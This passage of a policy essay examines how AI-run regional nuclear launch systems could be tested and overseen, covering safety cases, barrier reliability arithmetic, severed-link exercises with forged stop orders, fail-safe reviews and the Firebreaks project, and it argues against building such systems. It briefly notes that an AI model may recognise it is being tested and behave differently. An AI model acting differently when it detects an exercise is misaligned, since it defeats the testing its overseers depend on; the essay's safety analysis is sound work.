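Engineers usually test a system's reliability by running it under the conditions it will face. For a regional system, those conditions include a nuclear attack, a missing government and an enemy trying to deceive it. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of a US intelligence agency points out that Directive 3000.09 already requires "realistic" testing, and proposes that the Pentagon approve models only for specific uses. That works for software that finds vehicles in photographs, because testers have plenty of photographs, but they have no record of how regional commands behave after a nuclear strike destroys the national leadership.

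Introducing these systems gradually would not solve the problem either. Chin and colleagues advise organisations to give an AI system responsibility in small, reversible steps, and to take some back if it does worse than what it replaced. But a regional system might run for 30 years before the first clear sign that it does worse, and that sign could be a wrongful launch.

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Regulators of nuclear power stations, among others, require them. For a regional system, the main claim might be that it will never launch while a lawful government exists and has not ordered it to. Engineers would break this into smaller claims:

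- The lease expires on time.
- The weapons stay locked without two officers' keys.
- The system obeys a genuine stop order.
- No other route to a launch exists.

Testers can check a timer or a lock repeatedly, but they cannot check whether the AI would tell an accident from an attack in a real war. A sound safety case would therefore show that the weapons stay locked even if the AI is wrong when a mistake would do the most harm.

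Dividing the claim also reduces the number of trials needed. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a wrongful launch would happen less than once in a million losses of contact. If a launch required two separate barriers to fail, and each failed less than once in a thousand times, about 3,000 trials of each without a failure would support roughly the same figure. This holds only if the barriers fail independently, as American engineers in 1961 wrongly thought their communication lines did.

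A safety case for the "always" requirement is harder to make, since retaliation depends on what survives and on how the AI judges it. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) argues that the American methods for estimating reliability may give commanders false confidence even in procedures and weapons already in service.

Testing each region alone would also miss faults that arise between them. McDonnell and colleagues list unpredictable interactions among AI systems as one of the technical risks of using AI in nuclear operations. An exercise with severed links could reveal such faults. With the weapons physically disconnected, controllers would cut the links without warning, give each region different information about the war, and leave the regions out of contact for days. They would then send one genuine stop order and one forged one. The exercise should continue after the links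 return, because most of the damage in the GitHub case happened after reconnection.

Officers who know that the weapons are disconnected may behave more calmly than they would in a war, and an AI model may recognise that it is in an exercise. A rival could also take the sudden silence as a sign of war. The state could reduce that danger by announcing the month of the exercise but not the day.

### Fail-safe reviews and Firebreaks

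A fail-safe review is an independent examination of how well a state's nuclear systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Berghofer finds that only the United States is known to have carried out a comprehensive one. Congress ordered both US reviews and assigned them to people who had access to classified information but did not belong to the nuclear establishment. The first, from 1990 to 1992, had to examine both sides of the always/never dilemma: the timely, reliable execution of authorised orders and protection against unauthorised use.

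Congress ordered the second review in 2022, citing new threats in cyberspace, outer space and information warfare. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that nobody had yet briefed Congress on the results. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, the review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing. The Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, is more likely to know because it helped Congress set up the review. Neither account includes the review's findings.

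The group's senior director, Isabelle Williams, argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment stays central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. She wants new reviews that take AI into account. Shanahan would extend the reviews to conventional weapons, intelligence systems and computer networks that feed into nuclear decisions. A regional system might follow its rules and still launch because an intelligence tool outside the nuclear establishment had indicated that the capital was destroyed.

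The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Support for Space Security and Stability* notes that a state can review its own arsenal without a treaty, a negotiating partner or inspectors. This makes reviews one of the few safeguards available while arms control is failing. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* lists workshops on the idea with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain. But secrecy limits what a review can achieve. A government committed to automatic retaliation could ignore the findings, and a rival would learn nothing that made it feel safer.

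The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network run Firebreaks, a project to write a list of specific policies for reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations, with money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, the partners will test the policies in tabletop exercises set in the United States, then ask experts whether they would suit other nuclear states.

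The second stage may matter more than the first for an AI-run arsenal, because the states with the strongest motive to build one are probably those that most fear a strike on their central command. A policy that assumes several surviving command posts and a clear line of succession may suit the United States but be useless to North Korea. Tabletop exercises can reveal that two officials expect different people to take charge, but they cannot measure how often a model would fail.

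### Whether to build one at all

Many of these safeguards make an AI-run arsenal safer by making it less automatic. If launch codes are withheld, the system does nothing by default, and a quorum of officers must approve a launch, the AI no longer decides when to fire. A state that leaves out those safeguards to make retaliation certain has a weapon that it cannot test under realistic conditions and may be unable to stop, so on this view the only adequate safeguard is not to build the system.

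Nathan Orlando's article supports this conclusion with deterrence theory. According to RTVI's summary, he draws on the strategists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, who thought deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation. Automatic retaliation saves time by giving up reassessment when communication has already failed.

The killing of Iran's leaders in 2026 gave governments that fear decapitation fresh reason to worry. They can argue that going without automation is also dangerous. A government that cannot count on retaliating after its leaders die may give launch authority to more officers, fire on an uncertain warning or strike first. An AI system with strict conditions might be safer than a frightened officer who has lost contact. ChinaTalk introduced its interview with two former American officials by promising to explain why the United States does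 not need an automated nuclear chain of command "but Russia does".

The reply is a good argument for making retaliation possible after the leaders are dead, but not for letting a machine decide whether to retaliate. Weapons that survive an attack, several successors and a quorum of officers would meet most of the need. McDonnell and colleagues think AI might help by making nuclear forces harder to destroy and giving leaders more time to decide, and neither use requires giving it the power to launch.

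The reply is strongest for a state with few weapons, no reliable submarines and a leader who does not trust his officers. More states could find themselves in that position if AI made submarines easier to find, a possibility the ChinaTalk interview also covers. Such a leader might prefer software to officers who could plot against him, but people would still have to write the software, maintain it and hold its keys. Torges warns that in a fully automated force, a few insiders could use those positions to seize power. The leader would therefore still depend on people he did not trust, and there would be fewer of them.
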